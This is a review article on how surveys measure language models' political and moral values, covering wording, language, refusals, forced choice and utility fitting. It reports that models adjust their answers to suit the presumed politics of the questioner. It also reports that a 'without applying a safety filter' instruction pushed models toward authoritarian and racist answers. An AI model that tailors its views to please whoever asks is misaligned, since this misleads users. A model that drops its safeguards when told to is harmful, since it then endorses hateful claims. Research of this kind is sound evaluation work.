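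Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the models' values shows how easily the selection of items can exaggerate differences. They report that Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Some models expressed "business effectiveness" 4.5 times as often as another. But these counts come only from the high-disagreement scenarios, and the grader listed only the values that set each response apart from the others. Both steps left out most of what the models have in common. The results can show which values distinguish the models in hard cases, but not whether the 4.5-fold difference holds in everyday conversations.

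Using the random scenarios instead would help only partly, because the researchers generated those to force a conflict too. The models that wrote them also refused many requests on sensitive topics, so the scenarios under-represent serious biological and chemical risks, much as a legislature's voting record omits bills that a gatekeeper kept from a vote.

To estimate how often two models differ in ordinary use, a researcher would need to know how common the hard cases are. Suppose the models give different answers to 80% of requests like the selected ones and to 5% of all others. The selected items can be used to estimate only the first figure. If hard cases make up 1% of requests, the models will differ on about 6% of all requests. If hard cases make up 20%, the models will differ on 20%.

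## Wording, language and who seems to be asking

A model's score depends on the wording and language of the questions and the instructions around them, as well as on which questions the test-maker chose.

Framing changes how a question is presented without changing the issue. "The city should allow old diesel cars in the centre" and "The city should ban old diesel cars from the centre" are about the same policy, so anyone who agrees with one ought to disagree with the other. Other changes look like rewording but alter the issue. "The city should ban old diesel cars, which give children asthma" adds a factual claim, and "The city should ban all diesel cars" proposes a different policy with a different cutpoint. A respondent can answer these differently from the original without being inconsistent.

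### How much wording affects people

In a 1940s survey by Rugg, 54% of respondents would forbid public speeches against democracy, but 75% would not allow them. Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (*Positive vs. Negative*, 2016) looked for the same effect in a voting advice application for the 2014 city election in Utrecht. They wrote positive and negative versions of 16 of its 30 statements and randomly assigned visitors to different versions. Six of the negative statements used a verb such as "ban" instead of "allow", and ten used "not" or "none".

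The 31,112 users in the analysis answered on a five-point scale, which the researchers recoded so that a higher score always meant a more favourable view of the subject. Negative verbs raised the average score from 3.03 to 3.08, equivalent to one user in 20 moving up one point. Adding "not" or "none" raised it from 2.98 to 3.00. The verbs had a larger effect among users with little education and interest in politics (0.39 standard deviations, against 0.06 in the most sophisticated group).

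A small average effect can result from larger effects in opposite directions. Holleman and colleagues estimate that for 80% of questions, the effect of a negative verb would lie between −0.59 and +0.69 points. However, their statistical model lets the average answer vary between questions but holds the wording effect constant, so this range probably reflects differences in opinion between the issues. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the average effect than about the effect on any single question.

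### Loaded terms and loaded premises

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One experiment used pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Another used questions or statements written around opposing premises. For example, one version might mention pressure on public services before asking about immigration policy, while the other might mention economic growth.

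The models answered either on a five-point scale or in up to 50 words of free text. Three of the ten models also served as judges and placed the written answers on the same scale. These are the average differences between the two versions, where a positive number means that the model moved towards the side that the wording favoured:

| Change | Models | Five-point scale | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
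| Loaded terms | 7 downloadable | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.27 to 0.92 |
| Loaded terms | 3 proprietary | 0.16 to 1.01 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Loaded premises | 7 downloadable | 0.37 to 1.26 | 1.02 to 2.21 |
| Loaded premises | 3 proprietary | 0.34 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 1.79 |

Every model moved in the expected direction in both formats. The average effect across all ten was 0.74 points for terms and 1.14 for premises. Swapping the terms changed which side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for the downloadable models and 4.2% for the proprietary ones. Among the proprietary models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on the five-point scale, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

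These effects are far larger than the 0.05 points found in Utrecht, but they don't show that models are more suggestible than people. The Utrecht researchers reworded positive statements as negative ones, whereas Macmillan-Scott and colleagues chose terms for their political associations and didn't ask people the same questions.

The researchers acknowledge that the loaded terms also differ in meaning, not just framing. "Illegal immigrants" implies that the people broke the law, while "undocumented migrants" leaves this open. Still, both questions in each pair are about the same policy, so this experiment comes reasonably close to isolating the effect of wording.

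The experiment with premises doesn't measure changes of opinion. The models rated separate statements on a five-point scale, and the researchers reversed the scores for statements from one side. A model that answers "agree" (4) to everything therefore scores 4 on statements from one side and 6 − 4 = 2 on statements from the other, so it shows an effect of 2 points without changing its position. A respondent can also consistently believe both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy. The results are still useful because they show how readily models go along with what a question assumes.

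The effect of loaded terms also depended on the topic, averaging 1.10 points for the war in Gaza, 1.01 for gun control and 0.28 for immigration. A test-maker's choice of issues therefore affects how much the wording matters.

### Who the model takes the questioner to be

A question can also suggest who is asking it, and *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* tested how models respond to this. The researchers put 1,643 items to six models with no introduction, then repeated 587 of them with different opening sentences. One was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". Others introduced the questioner as a university researcher auditing AI, or as a researcher at a think tank, either the progressive Center for American Progress or the conservative Heritage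 Foundation.

For 500 of the items, the researchers had survey answers from Democrats and Republicans and could calculate which party's answers were closer to the model's:

| Questioner | Items on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| University researcher | within 5 points of no introduction |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

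The Republican introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most items. On the Political Compass, five of the six crossed from the left to the right of the midpoint, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed on the left. The think tanks had similar but weaker effects compared with the matching party labels.

The researchers calculate that the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, but this ratio is unstable because it divides by a number close to zero. When they averaged four runs, the leftward shift disappeared on one of their two distance measures. The percentages are a better guide. Agreement with Democrats rose 10–17 points for the Democratic asker and fell 28–62 points for the Republican one. Part of that asymmetry is unavoidable, since a model that already sides with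 Democrats on 75% of items has only 25 points left to gain. In the other study, loaded wording had the opposite asymmetry. Wording from the side that liberals tend to favour moved answers 0.74 points from a baseline, while wording from the other side moved them only 0.23, although the baseline came from different questions.

The audit's researchers conclude that standard tests partly measure deference to a presumed questioner. On this account, a model given a multiple-choice political question with no introduction infers that an academic is asking and gives the left-leaning answer it assumes the academic wants. When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. They also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan items. The models named the Democratic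 answer 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% when the questioner was introduced as a progressive Democrat, and 19% when the questioner was introduced as a conservative Republican.

These guesses are suggestive but don't show that deference causes the usual result. A model may assume that the questioner shares its own view. The models also rated the presumed questioner's politics at 3.9 on average, just below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

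A smaller experiment in the same study is more direct evidence against the theory. The researchers introduced the questioner as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing civics homework. If the models leaned left mainly to suit an academic, their answers should have shifted well to the right for the ordinary American and the retiree. The answers did shift right, but by less than a tenth as much as they did for the conservative Republican on the same items. The student made almost no difference. The researchers did not ask what answers the models thought these people wanted, so the experiment isn't conclusive.

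The Republican result could also arise because the model treats "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers reply that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas models committed to their views should have resisted an instruction. But those models would also have moved furthest if every model had followed the instruction and given typical Republican answers. With only six models, the correlation also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

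The loaded-terms study provides better evidence on this point. Before each survey question, it gave eight of its models a short biography of the user, which is harder to mistake for an instruction to play a role. The models' answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on the five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. So models do adapt to a user's stated politics, but it is much less certain that this explains their left-leaning answers when they are told nothing about the user.

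### What happens in another language

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass. These are the economic scores, where negative numbers are on the left:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
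| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

In English, the three OpenAI models have almost the same score, so a researcher who tested only in English would conclude that successive versions did not differ. In French, the oldest and newest are 6.6 points apart. All the economic scores are left of centre, but the order of the models depends on the language. Four or five of the ten pairs of models change order between English and another language, depending on the language and the axis. Some of these pairs were nearly tied to begin with.

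GPT-3.5's more right-wing score in French does not by itself show that the model has more right-wing views in that language, because changing the language also changes the questionnaire. Suppose agreeing with a statement is the right-wing answer, and the English version has its cutpoint at 0.2 on a left-right scale. The French translation is slightly stronger, which moves the cutpoint to 0.5. A respondent at 0.4 will agree in English and disagree in French, even though their position is the same. The difference between the two scores therefore combines any change in the model's behaviour with any change in the questionnaire.

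To narrow down the explanation, the researchers looked for changes of meaning in the official Spanish translation and flagged ten of the 62 statements. Leaving these out did not reverse any of the robust differences between Spanish and English. They then used DeepL, a translation program, to produce new Spanish and French versions from the English. In the new Spanish version, 55 of the 62 statements differed in wording from the official one. Of the 13 differences between languages that were robust with the official versions, 12 remained robust and kept their direction.

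A quirk of the official translations therefore can't explain the overall pattern. But two translations can share a problem if a political term has no close equivalent in the other language. Comparing the questionnaires properly would require respondents whose views don't depend on the language, such as bilingual people who answer both versions.

Rewording a questionnaire within one language also changed the scores. The researchers translated each questionnaire into German and back to get new wordings with roughly the same meaning. In English, this moved the economic scores of four of the five models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right. They collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so wording may not account for the whole change, but the change is as large as many of the differences between languages.

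*Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight downloadable models on the Political Compass in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and other features. Because the researchers spread the combinations evenly, they could estimate each feature's typical effect while the others varied. Changing the language often moved scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answer labels (letters or numbers) also had appreciable effects.

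In one prompt, the opening sentence was an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this sentence moved the social scores of all 12 model variants towards the authoritarian end, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by 1.3 categories on the four-category scale. The instruction did not mention politics, but a model would normally challenge many of the test's authoritarian statements.

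When the researchers told larger models to answer as, say, a left-wing libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian, the resulting positions were arranged in roughly the same way in every language. A study by Weeber and colleagues, which Levy Yeyati's team cites, found very few differences across five Western European languages when six models answered 239 statements from voting advice applications. Whether language has a large effect therefore depends on the model and the questionnaire.

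### Instructions, sampling settings and further training

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, compared the effect of instructions with that of sampling settings, which control how software picks words from a model's predictions. They gave four small models the test with ten prompts and eight combinations of settings. They also fine-tuned (further trained) each model on eight data sets, four of which contained political text. In all, they collected 2,693 completed tests.

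The sampling settings had almost no detectable effect on the original models' scores. The one exception was Falcon 3, whose score changed with the number of candidate answers the software kept under consideration. The wording of the prompt strongly affected economic scores and affected social scores less consistently. Kamal and colleagues tested each setting separately without first removing the variation due to prompts. This makes small effects hard to detect, so it is safer to conclude that the settings had barely any effect than that they had none.

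Fine-tuning changed the scores whether or not the text was political. Neutral text significantly changed the social score in 15 of 16 combinations of model and training task, and political text did so in 13 of 16. Each kind of text significantly changed the economic score in 11 of 16. These counts don't measure the size or direction of the changes, but they suggest that a shift after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model has absorbed the politics of its training data.

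In an early version of the study, Kamal and colleagues said that people do not change their answers when the framing changes, which is too strong given the Dutch experiment. In the published version, they limited the claim to differences in instructions, such as "answer this question" versus "state your opinion".

The small effect of sampling settings on average scores doesn't make them unimportant. Temperature, for example, affects how sensitive a model appears to be to wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* explains this with the law of total variance:

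Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Here C is the score and s is the version of the prompt. The first term is the average variation when the same prompt is repeated, and the second is the variation between prompts. Take a single item, scored 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree", and a model that is 51% likely to agree with one wording and 49% likely to agree with another:

| Temperature | Agrees, wording A | Agrees, wording B | Variance within a wording | Variance between wordings |
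|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% | 0.2499 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |

At a temperature of zero the model always gives its most likely answer, so it looks perfectly consistent when the researcher repeats either wording and completely inconsistent when the researcher switches wordings. The total variance is 0.25 in both cases. The study found a similar trade-off in its four largest models, where total variation stayed roughly constant as the temperature changed. A researcher who uses one prompt at a temperature of zero will get the same answer every time and may overlook how uncertain the model is.

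### Moral and personal values

Questions about moral and personal values have similar problems. Du and colleagues used a questionnaire that describes people with various values, and asked models how similar they were to each person. Mistral-7B always gave the same answer when a question was repeated exactly, but it kept that answer only 20.5% of the time after minor changes to the prompt. Picking at random from the six options would match the original answer about 17% of the time.

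They also had the models write about each item ten times instead of choosing an option, then checked whether all ten texts took the same stance. Mistral-7B was consistent on 10% of the questionnaire's items, and GLM4-9B, the least consistent model when choosing options, was consistent on 57.5%. The two formats therefore rank the stability of these models' values in opposite order. Part of the inconsistency comes from texts that repeated the question without taking a stance.

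Asking the models for their confidence did not help identify the stable answers, as their stated confidence correlated at most weakly with the models' consistency (between −0.36 and 0.30).

In another experiment, a second copy of the model argued against the first copy's choice for up to nine rounds. On dilemmas with two options, Llama-3-8B changed its choice after a single round in 91.9% of cases. An argument adds content that a reasonable respondent may find persuasive, so this isn't a framing effect. But Llama-3-8B tends to pick the second option, so many of its original choices probably did not reflect a value it could have defended.

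All four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models may be steadier. The study also required answers in English and used a single theory of values, so it doesn't settle whether models express different cultural values in different languages.

### When sensitivity is an error and when it is a fact about the model

Whether a question's wording, its language or the apparent identity of the user biases a score depends on what the score is supposed to describe. Some chatbot users write about "illegal immigrants" and others about "undocumented migrants". Some mention their politics, and some ask questions in French. If a model answers them differently, the difference is part of its behaviour. A researcher makes an error by testing one version of a question and applying the result to every user.

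Suppose a model sides with Democrats on 75% of items when the user says nothing about politics, 90% when the user says they are progressive and 20% when the user says they are conservative. These figures are close to those in the audit. If 10% of users say they are progressive, 10% say they are conservative and the rest say nothing, the model sides with Democrats in 71% of its answers overall. If the first two groups are 40% each, the overall figure is 59%. A test that leaves out the user's politics would give 75% in both cases. Even the correct average would not show that progressives and conservatives get very different answers.

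Some sensitivity to how a question is presented is weak evidence of how a model behaves in use. People rarely label the possible answers A to D when they ask a chatbot about politics, so any effect of those labels is mostly a problem with the test. The same is true if a model's answer changes because a translator accidentally made a statement stronger.

Other cases depend on how the model understood the question. One Political Compass statement is about always supporting "my country". If a model takes this to mean France when it reads the French version, it may answer differently because the question is then about a different country.

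Even an effect that occurs in ordinary use has to hold across different wordings. With the official questionnaires, GPT-3.5's economic score was 4.8 points further right in French than in English. The gap was 5.6 points with the new translation and 2.6 with the reworded questionnaires, so it probably reflects how the model responds in French. The model also scored further right in Spanish than in English, by 2.1 points with the official versions and 2.7 with the new translation, but this gap disappeared when the researchers reworded the statements. The Spanish result therefore depends on which questionnaire is used.

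## Forced choice, answer scales and refusals

The answers an item allows matter as much as its wording. One Political Compass statement is "The rich are too highly taxed." A respondent might refuse to answer, say that it depends on the country and the tax, or have no preference. A forced choice turns all of these into agreement or disagreement. If there are only two options, it also hides how strongly the respondent holds a view, because a slight leaning and a firm conviction produce the same answer.

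Scales with more options record some information about how strongly a model agrees or disagrees, but researchers have to decide how many points each answer gets. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* gave two points for "strongly agree" and one for "agree". If two models take the same side on every statement, but one always uses "strongly" and the other never does, the first model's score will be twice as far from the centre. The score can't show whether that model has firmer views or just tends to pick the ends of scales.

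### How researchers forced an answer

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier articles that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four options. To see what this pressure did, the researchers gave the 62 statements and the options to ten models without telling them to choose. A response was valid if it picked a single option. These are some of the results, from January 2024:

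| Model | Valid answers without pressure |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions), an older GPT-3.5, Zephyr | none |
| A newer GPT-3.5 | 1 of 62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% |
| Mistral 7B (two versions) | 71.0% and 75.8% |

The researchers read 100 of the invalid responses and found that 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and only 6 refused to answer, although 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion.

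They then increased the pressure to answer in four steps, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral model gave a valid answer every time. The GPT-3.5 models did so at least 80.6% of the time, while the GPT-4 models still gave almost no valid answers. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. The choice of forcing prompt therefore affected which models a study could score.

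In the last experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B wrote free text about each statement, such as a blog post. This removed the list of options, but the models still had to take a clear side. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

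Such a one-sided result suggests that the list of options encouraged agreement, the writing tasks encouraged disagreement, or both. Röttger and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, but they suspected a general tendency to disagree in free text, where 79% of 200 sampled responses disagreed with the statement.

### What newer models do

Newer models usually pick an option when told to. In April 2026 *Political Bias Audits* asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to respond with exactly one letter. Only 6.8% of the answers in the first stage and 5.5% in the second were unusable. These low rates show that the models follow formatting instructions, but not that they have firmer views than GPT-4 had.

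In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models the 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from the study by Chiu and colleagues, where direct questions and dilemmas had produced very different rankings. This time, the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing one of the two options. When asked directly which of two values mattered more, even the most decisive model gave one of these neutral answers in 48.2% of comparisons, and some models always did. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly chose an action, but the small Ministral models were neutral in nearly every case.

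Mahajan and colleagues then dropped the neutral answers and compared each model's ranking of values from the direct questions with its ranking from the dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when both formats forced a choice and about 0.7 when only the direct questions allowed neutral answers. Many of the forced answers to direct questions were apparently close to arbitrary, which hid a fair amount of agreement between the two rankings. Part of the gap that Chiu and colleagues found between stated preferences and choices may therefore come from forcing models to state a preference.

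When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that many models have no clear order of values in context. The low correlations may also be due to a lack of data, because a model that answers neutrally in most dilemmas makes few choices from which to calculate a ranking. The dilemmas in which it picks a side may also be unusual.

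### Refusals as missing data

Legislators leave gaps in their records too. If John Kerry's absences while campaigning had little to do with what each vote was about, they mainly made the estimate of his position less precise. Abstention causes bias when members abstain because of the vote itself. For example, a member who disagrees with party leaders may stay away instead of voting against them. The record then contains mostly votes on which the member agreed with the leaders, so the member looks more loyal than they are.

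The same problem arises when a model declines to answer on some topics more than others. Suppose a test has 50 items on welfare and 50 on crime. If the model answered everything, it would give the left-wing answer to 40 of the welfare items and 10 of the crime items, or 50% overall. But it declines 10% of the welfare items and 80% of the crime items, regardless of which side it would have taken. That leaves 45 answers on welfare, 36 of them left-wing, and 10 on crime, 2 of them left-wing, so 69% of its answers are left-wing.

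| Treatment of the 45 missing answers | Left-wing share |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 69% |
| Count each as half left-wing | 60.5% |
| Assume all would have been right-wing | 38% |
| Assume all would have been left-wing | 83% |

Leaving out the refusals makes a balanced model look clearly left-wing, because four-fifths of the remaining answers are about welfare. Counting the refusals as moderate answers reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Without further assumptions, the data show only that the share of left-wing answers is between 38% and 83%.

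Studies of AI models use several of these rules. Levy Yeyati and colleagues left out unusable answers, and Barmettler filled gaps with the midpoint. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, divided each response without a valid option equally among all the options. On a symmetrical scale, this affects the average in the same way as using the midpoint, but it makes the model's answers look more spread out.

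Treating a refusal as missing data assumes that the model has an answer it did not give. That makes sense if a developer has trained the model to avoid a topic but the model's views still affect its other work, such as the news stories it writes. It makes less sense if the model would argue both sides for any user who asked, as in most of the invalid responses that Röttger and colleagues read. In that case the balanced discussion is the model's answer, and the 50% in the example describes answers that no user would get. Researchers can avoid choosing between these views by reporting both the share of items the model answers (55% in the example) and the share of those answers that are left-wing (69%).

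### Estimating declining and leaning separately

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, built this separation into a two-stage item response model. They wrote 105 statements about American economic and social politics and asked language models how far they agreed with each one. The models answered in free text, and another model sorted each answer into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

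The first stage estimates how likely a model is to decline. In its standard form, the equation is

Pr(model declines item i) = L(α_i(θ − β_i))

L is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and is very similar to the curve F in the voting model. θ is the model's general tendency to decline. The item's difficulty, β_i, is the value of θ at which a model declines half the time, and α_i is the item's discrimination.

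The second stage uses only the remaining answers and estimates a separate θ for how far the model leans left or right. For two neighbouring answers on the scale, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the chance of the higher one is

Pr(higher of the two) = L(α_i(θ − β_ij))

Each step j on each item has its own threshold, β_ij, and the α's are re-estimated. The analyst therefore doesn't have to assume that "strongly agree" counts exactly twice as much as "agree".

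To estimate the item numbers, the researchers needed models with known leanings. They fine-tuned left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.2 1B, then collected 105 answers to each statement from each of the six models. These are the average rates of declining:

| Version | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.55% | 55.02% |
| Left-wing | 0.42% | 3.54% |
| Right-wing | 1.66% | 12.56% |

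When the original models did answer, their estimated positions were between those of the left-wing and right-wing versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that unmodified models mostly avoid political positions and are less partisan than earlier studies suggested.

The first half of that conclusion has good support for GPT-3.5. The second half is weaker, because the scale runs between two versions that the researchers deliberately made partisan. A model could be in the middle of that range and still be well to the left of most voters. GPT-3.5's position also depends on the roughly 7% of its responses that took a side. Wachter and colleagues gave the partisan versions a system prompt (standing instructions) to reflect progressive or conservative values, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain why those versions rarely declined.

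Each statement received 630 answers, but from only six models, four of them built to disagree, so the figures for each statement may not apply to other models. The researchers describe the work as a pilot study.

The two-stage method can correct some of the bias in the welfare and crime example. If other models' answers show that the crime items generally attract right-wing answers, the second stage can adjust for this model having answered mostly welfare items. The method can't correct for a model that answers when its view is left-wing and declines when its view is right-wing, because that model's answers are misleading even within a single topic. Wachter and colleagues estimate the two stages separately, so the second stage can't use the first to detect this pattern.

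### Answer order and labels

When a model does choose, it may be responding to where an option is in the list (order bias) or to the letter or number beside it (label bias). *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one study it cites, by Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-30B picked A on 34.6% of a balanced set of 1,000 questions and D on 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 favoured C. Most of this bias came from the labels rather than the positions. Other studies have found strong order effects, and the preferred option varies from model to model.

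The order and labels of the options also affect models' answers to questions about values. Shen and colleagues gave open-weight models 206 questions from the World Values Survey, once with the options reversed and once with different labels, such as numbers instead of letters. Both changes altered many answers, even after the researchers averaged over three styles of prompt, but larger models' answers changed less.

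Shen and colleagues also found a possible source of error when researchers read off the probability a model gives to each answer label instead of having it write an answer. A language model treats "A" with a space before it as a different symbol from "A" without one, and using the wrong symbol could change the recorded answer to more than half of the questions.

If the options stay in a fixed order, a preference for one position can look like a value. *GYROval* tests cultural values with 225 two-option scenarios. A model's score is the share of its choices that express one side of a value, such as secular over sacred. Didenko and colleagues could identify the position of the option that counts toward the score in 141 scenarios, and it came second in 129 of them. Suppose two models have no cultural values, but one picks the second option 60% of the time and the other picks the first 60% of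 the time. On those 141 scenarios, they would score 58% and 42%.

Didenko and colleagues kept the order fixed because a pilot had shown no substantial order effect, but they no longer have the pilot's sample size or list of models. They plan to rerun the test with the options in both orders. The second options were also slightly longer and more cautiously worded, which could make some models more likely to choose them in either position.

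### A tendency to agree

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, has a similar effect. As Meyer and Wulff's team showed, it cancels out only when a test has equal numbers of statements worded in each direction. The Political Compass does not. The table splits the coding from *Political Bias Audits* by axis and leaves out six non-political statements. "Right" includes authoritarian and "left" includes libertarian:

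| Axis | Agreeing is right | Agreeing is left | Net score for agreeing with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 11 | 10 | 1 of 21 to the right |
| Social | 25 | 10 | 15 of 35 to the right |
| Both | 36 | 20 | 16 of 56 to the right |

If every statement has equal weight, a model with no political views that agrees with everything scores 16/56, or 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. *Political Bias Audits* gives the figure as 0.26, which matches 16 divided by all 62 statements. Nearly all of the effect is on the social axis. A model with no political views that agrees 60% of the time would score 0.06. The effect on a published score could differ, because the Political Compass doesn't weight its statements equally.

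A model that disagrees with everything scores just as far to the left, and its main lean is libertarian. This may explain why, in Röttger and colleagues' free-text experiment, 85% of GPT-3.5's changes and 69% of Mistral's on statements that affect the social axis were towards the libertarian end. Most of the social statements are authoritarian, so a general tendency to disagree would produce this shift without any change in values. On the economic axis, about two-thirds of each model's changes were to the right. The reversals all ran from agreement to disagreement, so most of these rightward changes must have been on left-wing statements that the models had agreed with in the multiple-choice format.

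A different scoring formula can remove the imbalance. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, took 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey and scored the two political sides separately:

bias = [(agree_R − disagree_R) − (agree_L − disagree_L)] / 2

Here agree_R is the share of right-wing statements that the model agrees with, and the other terms follow the same pattern. A model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0, however many statements each side has. The formula doesn't correct for one side's statements being easier to accept. For example, the audit codes the Political Compass statement that governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public as left-wing, but many conservatives would agree with it.

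### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

Asking a model to choose between two outcomes avoids acquiescence, since there is no statement to agree with. The best-known study of this kind is *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, who repeatedly made models choose between pairs drawn from 510 outcomes in 30 categories. According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), Mazeika's team found that a utility function could represent these choices by giving each outcome a number for how much the model values it. The preferences were also largely transitive, so a model that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C. The team argued that coherent values emerge as models get larger.

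One standard way to fit such a function assumes that each outcome's value varies randomly around an average every time the model considers it. The chance of choosing A over B is then

Pr(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the amount of random variation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that make the observed choices most likely. If every σ is 1, choosing A 60% of the time implies that its utility is 0.36 higher than B's, and choosing it 95% of the time implies a gap of 2.3.

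The formula uses only the differences between utilities, so adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the predicted choices. Suppose one model values privacy at 9 and care for others at 8, while another values them at 2 and 1. Both will choose privacy over care 76% of the time. The fitted utilities show that a model ranks privacy above care, but not whether it values them a lot or a little. The Elo ratings that Chiu and colleagues calculated from dilemmas have the same limitation. A value's rank can also fall because the model now values something else more.

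Forced choices can also make indifference look like a preference. Suppose a model is indifferent between outcomes A and B, and picks whichever is listed first. If the researcher always lists A first, the model will choose A every time, and the fitted gap will be very large. Presenting the pair in both orders brings the rate of choosing A back to 50%. This doesn't help if the model breaks ties by something that stays with the outcome, such as a familiar phrase in its description. At a temperature of zero, even a tiny advantage from such a phrase can decide every repetition, and the formula will again give a very large gap.

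### A test of coherence

Ajavi and colleagues argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a ladder of seven steps. After checking the ladders, they kept 100 and compared every step with 30 other statements. Each comparison had 20 trials, ten with the statements in each order.

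A model passed on a given ladder and comparison statement if its rate of choosing the ladder's version never fell from one step to the next. These are the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason before answering raised its pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points. Size had no consistent effect, since the mid-sized model did best in both columns. Ajavi and colleagues conclude that the earlier study overstated how coherent models' values are and that coherence does not simply grow with capability.

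The pass rates are hard to interpret on their own. A drop of one choice out of 20 at any step is enough for a model to fail, so some failures may be minor. A model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, because its rate never falls. The researchers also kept only ladders that GPT-5.5 had ranked in the intended order. This screens out badly written ladders, but it also means that a model whose values are consistent but differ from GPT-5.5's could fail.

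Some other evidence supports the original claim. Trhlik and colleagues found that models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across writing tasks. Mahajan and colleagues found that when direct questions allowed neutral answers, more capable models' answers matched their choices in dilemmas more closely (a rank correlation of 0.58 between capability and agreement across 16 models). When every question forced a choice, there was no such relationship. A model can have a stable overall order of priorities and still choose inconsistently between outcomes that it values about equally.

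### Does forced choice exaggerate values or mute them?

Some evidence suggests that forced choice exaggerates how opinionated a model is. GPT-3.5 declined 93% of Wachter and colleagues' statements, so any questionnaire that makes it take a side on every item will make it look far more opinionated than its users would find it. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar spot check from CDEval, an earlier test of cultural values, in which GPT-4 gave a balanced answer in five of six free-text responses.

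Other studies suggest the opposite. According to Didenko and colleagues, Kabir's team found that models' cultural leanings became stronger without a closed list of options. They also cite Dominguez-Olmedo's team, who found that models' survey answers were close to random once adjusted for order and label bias. These two results are compatible, although Didenko and colleagues present them as contradictory. If models choose partly by label, a closed format will show less of any leaning they have than free text will.

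A third group of results has no clear direction. Moore's team, also cited in *GYROval*, found that models were fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Faulborn and colleagues compared a five-point scale with nine free-text prompts on 11 models, the newest of which was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Using the five-point scale changed the scores much more than varying the free-text prompt did, but the changes followed no particular pattern.

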